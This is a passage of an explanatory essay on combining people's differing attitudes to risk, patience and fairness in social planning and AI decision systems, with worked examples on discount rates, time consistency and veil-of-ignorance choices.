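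Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that the criticism might also apply when people accept the same probabilities but differ in their attitudes to risk. A cautious person may think mainly about threats and a bold one about opportunities, so their reasons could conflict. That seems a weaker ground for overruling them than conflicting forecasts. Ana's and Ben's forecasts cannot both be right, but Ann can be careful with her own health while Bob takes chances with his without either making a mistake.

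*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a weaker principle, *Dominance Pareto*. Under this principle, society must follow a group if one member prefers an option overall and all the others find it at least as good in every possible state of the world. This would not bind the city in either case, because Ana and Ben would each lose from the treatment in one state, and under plan A Ann does worse on heads and Bob does worse on tails. The city could therefore reject the treatment and choose plan B. This solves the problem, but it removes much of the protection that made unanimity attractive. The city could also overrule two residents who agree on the odds and both want the safer of two plans, as long as the riskier one might turn out better for each of them.

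### One user or a thousand decisions

AI systems that make risky choices for people also raise the question of whose attitude to risk they should follow. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem* in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A system might stand in for a *low-level agent*, such as the driver or patient who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator who controls many decisions at once.

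Thoma notes that the standard approach to designing artificial agents makes them, in the ideal case, neutral about risk in pursuing their goals. People are often cautious, and their caution is not always irrational or immoral, so a system that acts for one person should be able to be as cautious as that person would be. But Thoma argues that neutrality is the only reasonable policy for someone responsible for many similar decisions, because it almost certainly produces better results overall.

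Suppose a medical system has to make Ann's choice for many patients. For each one, it can take 4 units for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the gambles are independent.

| Number of patients | Total from the certain option | Average total from the gambles | Chance that the gambles give a lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 1.8% |
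| 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Less than one in a billion |

The same arithmetic can reverse a single user's preference. Suppose Ann faces 100 small choices over her life, each between 0.04 units for certain and a coin toss for 0.1 or nothing. The certain options add up to 4 units. The tosses add up to 5 on average, with less than a 2% chance of a total below 4. With her square-root utility, taking all the tosses is worth about 4.99 units for certain. If an assistant refused every toss because she had refused the one large gamble, she would be almost a unit of welfare worse off by her own standards.

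The case of 1,000 patients is different because each patient faces only one toss, with the same risk as if they were alone. About 500 will end up with nothing. The higher total justifies the gambles only if one patient's gain can make up for another's loss. The risks must also be independent. If a new drug will work either for everyone or for no one, the chance of a lower total stays at 50% however many patients there are. Copies of one AI system that share a hidden flaw could create the same kind of risk.

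Thoma discusses two arguments for taking the individual user's perspective. If users are responsible for what a system does, it seems unfair to blame them for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases. And where reasonable people disagree about a trade-off, companies and governments can avoid imposing one view by letting users adjust the settings. But individual settings can leave everyone worse off. For example, each owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting, even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one.

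### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, draw a related distinction for AI agents, which carry out complex actions with little supervision. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should match that user's attitude to risk. Developers build a limited attitude to risk into an *off-the-shelf tool*, and users decide whether the tool suits them.

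A proxy that copies a reckless user's attitude to risk may harm other people, so Clatterbuck and colleagues ask what limits developers should place on the attitudes a system may adopt. They also warn of "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held accountable for the harm an agent does. With a tool, the developers' choice of risk attitude affects every user, and they may not have made that choice deliberately. The twelve language models may be an example, since they were cautious about investments without being asked to be.

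A proxy also needs to know its user's attitude to risk. Some philosophers hold that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk when we know them and be cautious when we do not. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* discusses what this view implies for people in the distant future. Nobody knows their attitudes, so the view seems to require caution on their behalf. Some have argued that this caution makes preventing extinction less desirable, because humanity's continued survival carries large risks. Mogensen raises objections to this argument.

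Even perfect proxies would not settle Blessenohl's dilemma. If Ann and Bob each had one, Ann's would choose a guaranteed 4 units over the toss, and Bob's would choose the toss over a guaranteed 5.5 units. Together, these choices produce plan A. A single system that maximised the city's total welfare would reverse both choices and produce plan B, which gives 1.5 more units however the coin lands. The developers therefore have to decide whether Ann and Bob may choose for themselves before deciding how much risk the system should take.

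## Can different degrees of patience be combined?

People who differ in patience disagree about plans that last for years, so a planner has time to change course, which a coin toss doesn't allow. Suppose half of the city's residents have a discount factor of 0.99 and the other half 0.97. As before, the lead pipes are worth 1,085 healthy years today to the patient half and 885 to the impatient half. The average is 985, so vaccination ranks first because it is worth 1,000.

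Now suppose the city has to postpone both programmes by 20 years. Each resident still ranks them as before, because the delay shrinks both benefits by the same proportion for that resident. But the average value is now 681 for vaccination and 684 for the pipes, so the city plans to replace the pipes. If it averages its residents' values again after the 20 years, it will switch to vaccination, although no resident has changed their mind and nothing unexpected has happened. The city's plans are not *time-consistent*, because it would drop its earlier plan when the time came to carry it out.

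### Why the average of two discount curves bends

A discount curve shows how much a benefit at each future date is worth today. With a constant discount factor, the curve falls by the same proportion every year. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two very impatient hotel owners, Alice and a new Bob, whose discount factors are 2/3 and 1/3.

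| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.198 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| Average | 1 | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| *Average as a share of the year before* | | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The last row keeps rising towards Alice's 0.667 because Bob's values shrink so quickly that Alice's soon make up nearly all of the average. The pair therefore look impatient about the next year and more patient about later ones, a pattern called *present bias*. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that if people value each year's benefits in the same way but differ in patience, every weighted sum of their utilities has this bias. For example, if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + *t*) as much to the group as the same benefit now, which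 is a half after one year and a third after two.

The planner could instead average the factors themselves and use 1/2 for every year. That curve has a constant rate and never produces a reversal, but it can lead the planner to decide against what everyone wants. Suppose a change to the hotel would bring each owner a benefit of 17 units now, a loss of 72 next year and a benefit of 72 the year after. The change is worth 17 − 48 + 32 = 1 to Alice and 17 − 24 + 8 = 1 to Bob, so both want it. At a factor of 1/2, it is worth 17 − 36 + 18 = −1, so the planner rejects it.

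### The theorem

Jackson and Yariv proved that no other method avoids both reversals and overruling everybody. Their theorem, published in 2015, concerns people who share one stream of benefits, such as a public budget. Each person has a constant discount factor and a utility function for the benefits in a given year. If their discount factors all differ, no smooth combined utility function can satisfy the Pareto principle, avoid dictatorship and be time-consistent. Time consistency here means that the ranking of two streams doesn't change when the same benefit is put in front of both, which pushes each back by a year, and doesn't depend on years in which the streams are identical.

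The proof starts from an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a consistent group must have a single constant discount factor. If that factor were higher than everyone's, the group would sometimes accept a delay that nobody wanted. If it were lower than everyone's, the group would refuse delays that everybody wanted. If it lay between two people's factors, the group would reject some change, like the one to the hotel, that pleased everyone. The group's factor must therefore equal some person's, and by a similar argument, its utility function must be that person's too.

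The theorem applies only when options can deliver benefits at several dates. If each option delivers everything at a single date, as in the city's three programmes, averaging the discount factors is consistent and compatible with the Pareto principle. With an average factor of 0.98, the pipes are worth about 980, so vaccination is the better choice now and after any postponement. Most public investments, such as hospitals and railways, have costs and benefits over many years, so this solution would not work for them.

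Voting doesn't help either. The voter with the median discount factor need not decide the outcome, unlike the median voter when residents chose how much to spend on pipes. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 1/2 and 1. In the version below, the last three columns show what each plan is worth to each voter.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Factor 0 | Factor 1/2 | Factor 1 |
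|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Plan Y | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Plan Z | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers Y to X, another prefers Z to Y, and a third majority prefers X to Z. The median voter's favourite is X, but it loses to Y.

### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine other people's patience. They asked 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, to make 38 choices, each of which set the payoffs for a group of three. They paid other participants according to these choices, so nobody gained from their own decisions.

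The researchers gave each group member a discount factor and used it as an exchange rate for later payments, so nobody had to wait for the money. In one choice, the first member had a factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third received 80 cents in every case. An early payment of 105 was worth 105 cents to each of the first two members. A payment of 160 one period later was worth 32 cents to the first and 144 to the second. The early payment therefore had the higher total for these two members, 210 cents against 176. When the researchers pushed both payments back by one period, the totals became 116 for the earlier payment and 136 for the later one. More than a third of participants chose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second.

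Across several pairs like this, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one participant was consistent. The rest had the opposite bias or a mixture. Just under a third of participants chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, while the others also gave some weight to equality. The choices are unlikely to be random. The researchers calculated that if participants had chosen by flipping coins, the chance of so many being present-biased would be about 1 in 10²⁸.

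The experiment is good evidence that people who try to be fair to patient and impatient members produce the pattern in the theorem. It is weak evidence about people's own patience, because most participants saw only the final payoffs, and anyone who added those up would reverse their choice. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, raise a further objection. The experiment did not test whether planners stick to their plans, because participants made each choice only once. To test that, the researchers would have had to let some time pass, pay out the first period's benefits and ask the same planners to choose again.

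### A hotel that never gets its new wing

The hotel shows what can happen when a planner does choose again. Alice and Bob each earn $3 million a year from it. In the year they expand it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and after that each earns $6 million a year. Alone, Alice would expand at once and Bob would never expand. The table gives each plan's value today, in millions of dollars.

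| Years before investing | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan for the pair is to wait exactly two years. Waiting gives Bob more of the early income he cares about, but after two years Alice loses more from further delay than Bob gains.

Suppose the planner reconsiders every year and always gives the two owners equal weight. After two years the hotel is unchanged, so the planner faces the same table and again prefers to wait two years. The hotel never expands, and the total is 13.5, less than from investing after any fixed delay of a year or more. Foreseeing this would not change the planner's decision, because investing immediately has the lowest total in the table and waiting looks better whatever the planner expects to happen later.

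A good policy therefore has to keep track of how much time has passed. A policy that looks only at the state of the hotel must do the same thing every year, so it can either invest at once, for a total of 13, or never invest, for 13.5. Choosing at random does a little better, since a planner who invests with a probability of 1/4 each year gets 13.67 on average. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, in any problem of this kind with finitely many states and actions, a policy can achieve the highest total using only the current state and a count of the years so far. The policy can eventually stop counting, because after enough years the most patient person's interests decide almost everything.

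A policy that counts the years is also easier to compute than a simpler one that doesn't. Unless two discount factors are extremely close, the time needed to find such a policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For policies that don't count the years, even deciding whether one can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time.

### Carrying the weights forward

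Millner and Heal argue that the theorem does not make inconsistency inevitable, because its consistency condition combines two properties. *Stationarity* requires that, on any single date, delaying two streams by the same amount does not change how the planner ranks them. *Time invariance* requires the planner to rank the streams that lie ahead in the same way every year. Together, these properties imply time consistency. A planner who respects both patient and impatient people cannot satisfy stationarity, but can still be consistent by giving up time invariance.

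The planner does so by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor every year. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights becomes 2 to 1 after one year and 4 to 1 after two. In year 1, investing at once scores 2 × 11 + 2, or 24, and investing a year later scores 24.33, so the planner waits. In year 2, investing at once scores 4 × 11 + 2, or 46, and waiting another year scores 45, so the planner invests, as the original plan required.

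The drawback is that the patient person's share of the weight keeps growing. Alice has half of the weight at the start, 80% after two years and 99.9% after ten. The shift is much slower for the city's residents, whose factors are 0.99 and 0.97, but the patient half would still have nearly nine-tenths of the weight after a century.

When people consume separately instead of sharing one stream, the same arithmetic determines who gets the goods. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reviews models in which the most patient person eventually consumes almost everything under any Pareto-optimal plan, however small the difference in patience. If each resident's utility is the logarithm of their consumption and the city starts by weighting residents equally, a patient resident will consume 7.7 times as much as an impatient one after 100 years. Impatient people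 get more consumption early on in return, which may satisfy them when they agree to the plan but will be little comfort to them in old age.

Millner and Heal defend the growing weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60, which a planner divides equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner, who considers only the future, would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. The growing weights take account of her past enjoyment, because they are equivalent to keeping the original weights and counting everyone's utility from the day of the inheritance, including past years. Ada's later years count for less because she cared less about them at 60.

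There is also some evidence that families behave like this. According to Millner and Heal, a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues rejected a model that treats a couple as one consistent person with a single discount factor, but found considerable support for a model in which the weights shift over time.

The defence is weaker for a city, because its population changes. Someone who moves there in year 30 would find that the weights had been shifting for decades according to the patience of people who had already enjoyed the early benefits. Restarting the calculation for newcomers would bring back the reversals. Millner and Heal consider a similar case, in which successive generations decide how much oil to extract. They think each generation will probably apply its own weights afresh, which makes time invariance a realistic description of what would happen, though they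 do not claim that it would be right.

### Why an ordinary reward function is not enough

Developers often train an AI system with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a discount factor, which sets how much future scores count. The reward is usually *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before or how long ago the process started. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proved that no Markovian reward can represent a combination of objectives with different discount factors. The theorem concerns several objectives within one agent, but the same difficulty arises when combining the objectives of several people.

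With a Markovian reward and one discount factor, there is always a best policy that makes the same choice whenever the situation is the same. The hotel is in the same condition in year 0 as in year 2, so if investing is a best choice in year 2, it is also a best choice in year 0. No reward of this kind can therefore make waiting two years strictly better than investing at once, which it is for Alice and Bob.

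The developer can solve the problem by letting the reward depend on the date. For example, the system could apply Alice's discount factor of 2/3 to everything, and count Bob's earnings in full in year 0, at half in year 1 and at a quarter in year 2. An ordinary year at the hotel, in which each owner earns $3 million, would then score 6 in year 0, 4.5 in year 1 and 3.75 in year 2, before discounting. This reproduces the best plan as long as the system keeps track of the date. If an update or a restart reset the date to year 0, the system would behave like the planner who always waits two more years.

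### How governments settle on one rate

Governments usually avoid these complications by issuing an official *discount rate*. A rate of 3% a year corresponds to a discount factor of 1/1.03, or about 0.971. Governments do not set official rates by averaging the public's patience, which could produce much higher rates. Pakhnin cites a survey of about 7,000 students in 53 countries, in which the students' choices implied a rate of 14% a year in Australia and 100% in the median country. Even at 14%, a benefit 30 years away would keep only 2% of its value.

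In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), the economist Martin Weitzman instead surveyed more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred discount rates averaged about 4%. He then averaged the discount factors that these rates imply, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose one expert recommends 1% and another 5%. Averaging their factors gives an effective rate of 2.8% for a benefit ten years away, but only 1.7% for one 100 years away, because by then the second expert's factor is close to zero. Weitzman's own schedule fell from 4% for the next few years to 1% for benefits a century or two away.

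This is the same curve as Alice and Bob's, but it can be justified differently. If the experts disagree about a fact, such as how fast the economy will grow, a government can learn who was right and revise its plans without being inconsistent. But waiting will not settle a disagreement about how much future people matter, so the government then faces the same problem as the hotel's planner. Weitzman asked for a single rate, so his survey mixed the two kinds of disagreement.

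*Discounting Disentangled*, a 2018 survey by Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, asked more than 200 experts about each component of the discount rate separately. The median recommended rate was 2% for benefits without risk, and more than three quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. People may therefore be able to accept a common rate even when they would each have chosen a different one. But the survey covered specialists on discounting, so it doesn't show that the public would accept 2%.

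Two of its authors have since helped change British government policy. The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would lower its discount rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). It updated *The Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, on 28 October. The main rate is now 3%, down from 3.5%, according to the University of York (2026). This raises the present value of a benefit 30 years away by about 16%. The government also promised to review the rate every five years.

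The change follows *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which built the 3% from a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for the risk of a typical project. Freeman and Groom based the 2% on a formula from welfare economics, government bond yields, a survey of interested parties and experts, and other countries' guidelines. Impatience for its own sake accounts for only half a percentage point in their formula. They relied partly on expert opinion to keep that figure, because good estimates of the public's preferences are scarce.

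The White House budget office lowered its main discount rate for judging regulations to 2% in 2023. In 2025 the new administration restored the 2003 guidance, under which agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth about $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%.

An official discount rate can also produce reversals if it falls over time. HM Treasury explains in a paper on the review that Britain's earlier rules set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommend a flatter schedule of 3%, 2.5% and then 2.25%, with a separate analysis of welfare beyond 125 years. Suppose one project would yield £100 million in year 40 and another £130 million in year 50. Under their schedule, the 2.5% rate applies today to the ten years between the two dates, so the second project is worth more.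 In year 20, both dates will be within 30 years, so the 3% rate will apply and the government will prefer the first project, even if it has learned nothing new.

Freeman and Groom also recommend that departments stop testing how their results change with different discount rates, and that the Treasury set one rate for each combination of risk level and length of time. This would make projects easier to compare, but it would hide cases where a small difference in patience changes the result. For projects that affect several generations, they recommend that departments publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people can debate fairness separately.

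The city's lead pipes are such a case, and the result also depends on how the city treats health. At 3%, the pipes' 1,200 healthy years are worth 893 today, less than vaccination. The British rules before the review set a special rate of 1.5% for health, which would make those years worth 1,034. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money and apply the standard rate, while letting the value of health rise as people become richer. If that value rises by 2% a year, the pipes are worth the equivalent of 1,088 healthy years today, which is again more than vaccination.

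## Can views about fairness be averaged like other preferences?

Replacing lead pipes would mostly help the poorest districts, so the city also has to decide how much weight to give that. It could survey residents and average their views on fairness, as it might for patience. But residents will also use those views to judge how the city combines their opinions.

Suppose the city asks three residents what share of its health budget it should reserve for the poorest district, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Dina, who cares only about the total benefit, says 0%. Emil says 10%. Farah, who wants to put the worst-off first, says 80%. Assume each resident's dissatisfaction equals the distance between their answer and the share the city chooses.

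| Rule | Result | Dina's dissatisfaction | Emil's | Farah's | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Mean | 30% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Midpoint of lowest and highest | 40% | 40 | 30 | 40 | 110 | 40 |

If Dina judges rules as she judges health programmes, by the total, she will choose the median. Farah will look at the most dissatisfied person and choose the midpoint. Here each woman's principle leads to the result nearest her own answer, though with other answers it might not. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, so choosing it counts one large dissatisfaction as worse than several small ones with the same total. Choosing the mean therefore also takes a position on fairness, between Dina's and Farah's.

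The city could ask the residents which rule to use and combine their answers. If Dina votes for 10%, Emil for the mean's 30% and Farah for 40%, the three rules now give 30%, 26.7% and 25%. Another round brings them within a percentage point of each other. The results converge here only because all three residents accept some figure between the extremes. A resident who believes that the poorest district has a right to clean water, whatever the others think, has no reason to join the first round. A proportional rule, which would let each view govern a share of the decisions, faces the same objection.

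*Individual preferences and social justice* argues that a theory of justice should help us judge the moral quality of a political process's results. If the city defines a fair result as whatever its survey yields, nobody can call the result unfair. The city can avoid this by treating the average as evidence about what is fair, but then it has to admit that the average could be wrong.

### Preferences about what other people get

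The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought some of these opinions should not count. In 1977 he distinguished *personal preferences*, about what we do or get ourselves, from *external preferences*, about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, Dworkin argued that giving people equal consideration means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring external ones, because including external preferences would lead to double counting.

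For example, suppose the city has one course of treatment, worth 10 units to Ana and 11 to Ben. Cara doesn't need it, but she dislikes people from Ben's district and would get 2 units of satisfaction from seeing Ana treated. The total is then 12 for treating Ana and 11 for treating Ben, so Ana gets the treatment. Her treatment has been counted twice, once for her and once for Cara, and Ben has lost out because Cara dislikes people from his district.

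In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) discusses a harsher case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority wants to remove a small minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that real prejudice is never intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that even weak prejudice can outweigh it if the majority is large enough. If each prejudiced person gains 0.01 units and each victim loses 100, removing the minority raises the total once the majority is more than 10,000 times as large. A system that added up preferences across a country of 60 million people could therefore favor removing a minority of a few thousand.

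Chang would exclude such preferences from social welfare and let principles of fairness decide only when people's preferences conflict, so that fairness never makes everyone worse off. Dworkin's rule is much harder for the city to adopt, because a wish for other people to have equal shares is also an external preference. The spectators in the 60-country experiment had nothing at stake, so Dworkin's rule would discard all their decisions. The city would then have no opinions about fairness left to average and would need to get its standard of fairness elsewhere.

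In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes only "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, so generous preferences still count. He argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. But a survey can't easily separate envy from a sense of justice, since two residents may both support taking money from a rich district, one out of envy and the other on principle.

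Manski (2025) argues that welfare economics must express the richness and variety of people's actual preferences over social states, which is a reason to keep external preferences. The double-counting objection is strong when the city adds Cara's satisfaction to Ana's health, but weaker when the city asks Cara once how much the worst-off should count. She is then judging the rule, as a voter would, and nobody adds her answer to Ana's benefit. Averaging such judgements still doesn't protect Ben from prejudice, since Cara could answer that his district should count for nothing.

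### Choosing without knowing who you are

The city might avoid the problem by asking people only about their own prospects, which is part of the appeal of the veil of ignorance. To someone who doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor, an unequal society looks like a gamble, so the inequality they accept will depend on their attitude to risk. If the argument works, the city can use its survey on risk instead of asking about fairness.

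Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what a person behind the veil should choose. Suppose one plan gives nine out of ten residents 20 healthy years and the tenth 4, while another gives everyone 5. Rawls thought that people behind the veil had no basis for assigning probabilities and should make the worst position as good as possible. This rule, called *maximin*, selects the second plan. Harsanyi assumed that they had an equal chance of being anyone and should maximise expected utility. Even a cautious person with a square-root utility function would then choose the first plan, valuing it as much as a guaranteed 18 healthy years, or slightly less. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. But equal chances are also an assumption, and Mongin and Pivato point out that if observers form their own probabilities,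 there can be as many social rankings as there are sets of probabilities.

Critics also object that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that people's gambles show how much things matter to them. If somebody pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000, winning must matter at least 1,000 times as much to them as losing $5, perhaps because they need a deposit for a car. Similarly, a person who risked their life to get a university education evidently wants one very much, and Harsanyi thinks society should give that wish high priority. This is reasonable, but a parent who wants an education just as much may refuse the risk for their children's sake, and Harsanyi's method would give that parent's wish less weight.

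An experiment in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) allows a more direct test. Participants in the United States imagined managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables of numbers showing how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. The numbers in one table work out as follows.

| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
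|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less happy guest | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Happier guest | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| *Total* | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

The first drink is the most equal, the second is best for the worse-off guest, the third has the highest total, and the fourth makes one guest as happy as possible. Maximin, the rule that picks the second drink, best described the choices of 83% of the 36 participants, while picking the highest total best described only 3%.

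In another version, 33 people imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. Maximin best described 16 of them (48%), compared with 30 of the 36 managers. The share best described by the highest total rose to 18%, and the share who went for the single highest number rose from 8% to 27%. Managers tended to explain their choices with words like "fair" and "balanced", while those imagining themselves as guests talked more about gambling or playing safe. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions when they compared total scores for each rule, but the drop in the number of people best described by maximin is larger than chance would usually produce.

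The stakes were only imaginary drinks, but the British life-satisfaction experiment points in the same direction. The typical person in it was more averse to inequality than to personal risk. If people are more careful with others than with themselves, a survey about risk will understate how much equality they want. Gates and colleagues also cite a 1987 study by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, in which people behind a veil of ignorance preferred to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, which was neither Rawls's rule nor Harsanyi's.

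### A coin toss for a kidney

Two people can be equally averse to inequality and still disagree about what should be equal. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a kidney, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, but the city has only one, which it can either give to Ana or allocate by coin toss. One person gets the full benefit either way, so Harsanyi's equally weighted sum gives both options the same value. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the toss is better because it gives Ben a "fair shake", and concluded that society should not have to follow expected utility theory.

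Harsanyi gave two answers, which Mongin and Pivato review. He first argued that public decisions should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already taken place. Before anyone knew who would be Ana and who would be Ben, each had the same chance of being the one who gets the kidney, so a second lottery adds nothing.

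Mongin and Pivato call the second answer sophisticated, but note that Grant and colleagues reply that a lottery over who you are need not follow the same rules as a lottery over what you get. Another objection is practical: an official who gave every kidney to a friend could also appeal to the lottery of life, and patients would be right to reject the excuse.

A common way to fix the formula is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss counts as better for Ben than being passed over. The toss would then have the higher total. But somebody would have to decide how much better losing the toss is, so the city's welfare figures would already contain a judgement about fairness.

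Anyone who accepts dominance and anonymity, the principles behind Ann and Bob's dilemma, faces Diamond's objection. However the coin lands, one patient gets a kidney and the other does not. Mongin and Pivato give a sharper example from Adler and Sanchirico, in which the two ideas of equality lead to opposite plans.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Ana 3, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 1 |
| Plan D | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |

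Plan D gives Ana and Ben equal prospects, with an average of 2 each. Plan C leaves a smaller gap between their final results, whichever way the coin lands. Suppose two residents use the formula that subtracts a quarter of the gap from the total. One applies it to average prospects and prefers plan D, by 4 to 3.5. The other applies it to the final results and prefers plan C, by 3.5 to 3. If the city averaged their coefficients, it would get 0.25 but still not know which plan either resident prefers.

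The choice also affects public budgets. Adler and Sanchirico favour judging by results, which typically means spending more to prevent disasters, such as terrorist attacks, that pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm a few people.

### One number for three attitudes

Economists often use one number to represent attitudes to risk, time and inequality together. It appears in the *Ramsey rule*, a standard formula for discount rates named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

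discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, and growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. η (eta) is about the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. If people in the future will be richer than we are, an extra pound will benefit them less, so the formula discounts it.

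Economists often use the same η to compare rich and poor people today and to measure caution about uncertain incomes. The table shows the effect of raising η from 1 to 2, with pure time preference at 0.5%, growth at 2% and continuous compounding.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Value today of £1 million in 50 years | £287,000 | £105,000 |
| Weight on a pound for someone with half the income | 2 | 4 |
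| Certain income as good as an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000 | £40,000 | £32,000 |

Suppose residents say that poor people should count for more, and the city responds by raising η to 2. This doubles the weight on someone with half the income, as they wanted. It also makes the city more cautious about risk and cuts the value of the future benefit by almost two thirds, neither of which they asked for. The future benefit loses value because the city expects future people to be richer, and the formula gives richer people less weight. If the city expected consumption to fall by 1% a year instead, the same increase in η would lower the discount rate from −0.5% to −1.5%, making future benefits more valuable.

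Averaging doesn't help when one person's attitudes to risk and inequality differ. If a resident's answers imply an η of 1 for risk and 2 for inequality, an average of 1.5 misrepresents both attitudes.

Harsanyi's weighted sum also makes aversion to inequality depend on caution about gambles. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) point out in *Fair management of social risk* that the sum can even favour inequality if people's utility functions differ. Suppose Ann and Bob keep their equal weights and earlier utility functions, and each has 5 units of welfare. Moving one unit from Ann to Bob raises their total utility from 0.96 to 0.99, because at that level the utility of Bob, who is bold, rises faster than that of Ann, who is cautious.

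### Setting the attitudes separately

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a method that separates aversion to inequality from aversion to risk. For each possible outcome, the planner uses only society's aversion to inequality to find the equal distribution that would be as good as the actual one. The planner then treats those equal levels as a gamble that everybody shares and evaluates it using people's attitudes to risk.

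For example, suppose a coin toss leaves two people with 1 and 9 units if it lands heads, and 4 and 16 if it lands tails. To account for inequality, the planner averages the square roots of the two amounts and squares the result, so heads is as good as 4 units each and tails as good as 9 each. If both people are neutral about risk, the coin toss is worth 6.5 units each for certain. If they are cautious, with logarithmic utility, it is worth 6 each. The planner can change the attitude to inequality without changing the attitude to risk, and vice versa.

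This can change real policies. The economist Christian Gollier recommended that unemployment allowances rise when wages fall. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that a separate concern for inequality can weaken or even reverse this conclusion, because allowances that rise with wages limit the gap between workers and the unemployed in good times.

The separation means that a planner can overrule a preference everyone shares. Fleurbaey and Zuber's basic method guarantees respect for unanimous preferences between gambles only when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin decides which of two people gets 81 units and which gets 9. Under a second plan, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Both people prefer the first plan, which gives each of them 45 units on average instead of 44.5. But the planner chooses the second because, by the square-root measure,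 it is as good as 42.25 units each, while the first is only as good as 36 each.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also prove that stricter requirements can remove the freedom their method offers. Suppose the planner must satisfy expected utility theory, follow unanimous preferences over both riskless results and equal gambles, and rank riskless results without considering attitudes to risk. Under mild further assumptions, the planner must then use maximin, which makes society's aversion to inequality as extreme as possible.

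Other models separate people's attitudes to risk from their attitudes to changes in consumption over time. In Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's well-known 1989 model, people can be very cautious about risk and still be willing to accept large changes in consumption from year to year. This separation generally means that they care how early they learn the result of a gamble, even if they can't act on the news. A city that used such models would also have to measure more attitudes for each resident, with questions that distinguish between them.

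### What people want from an impartial helper

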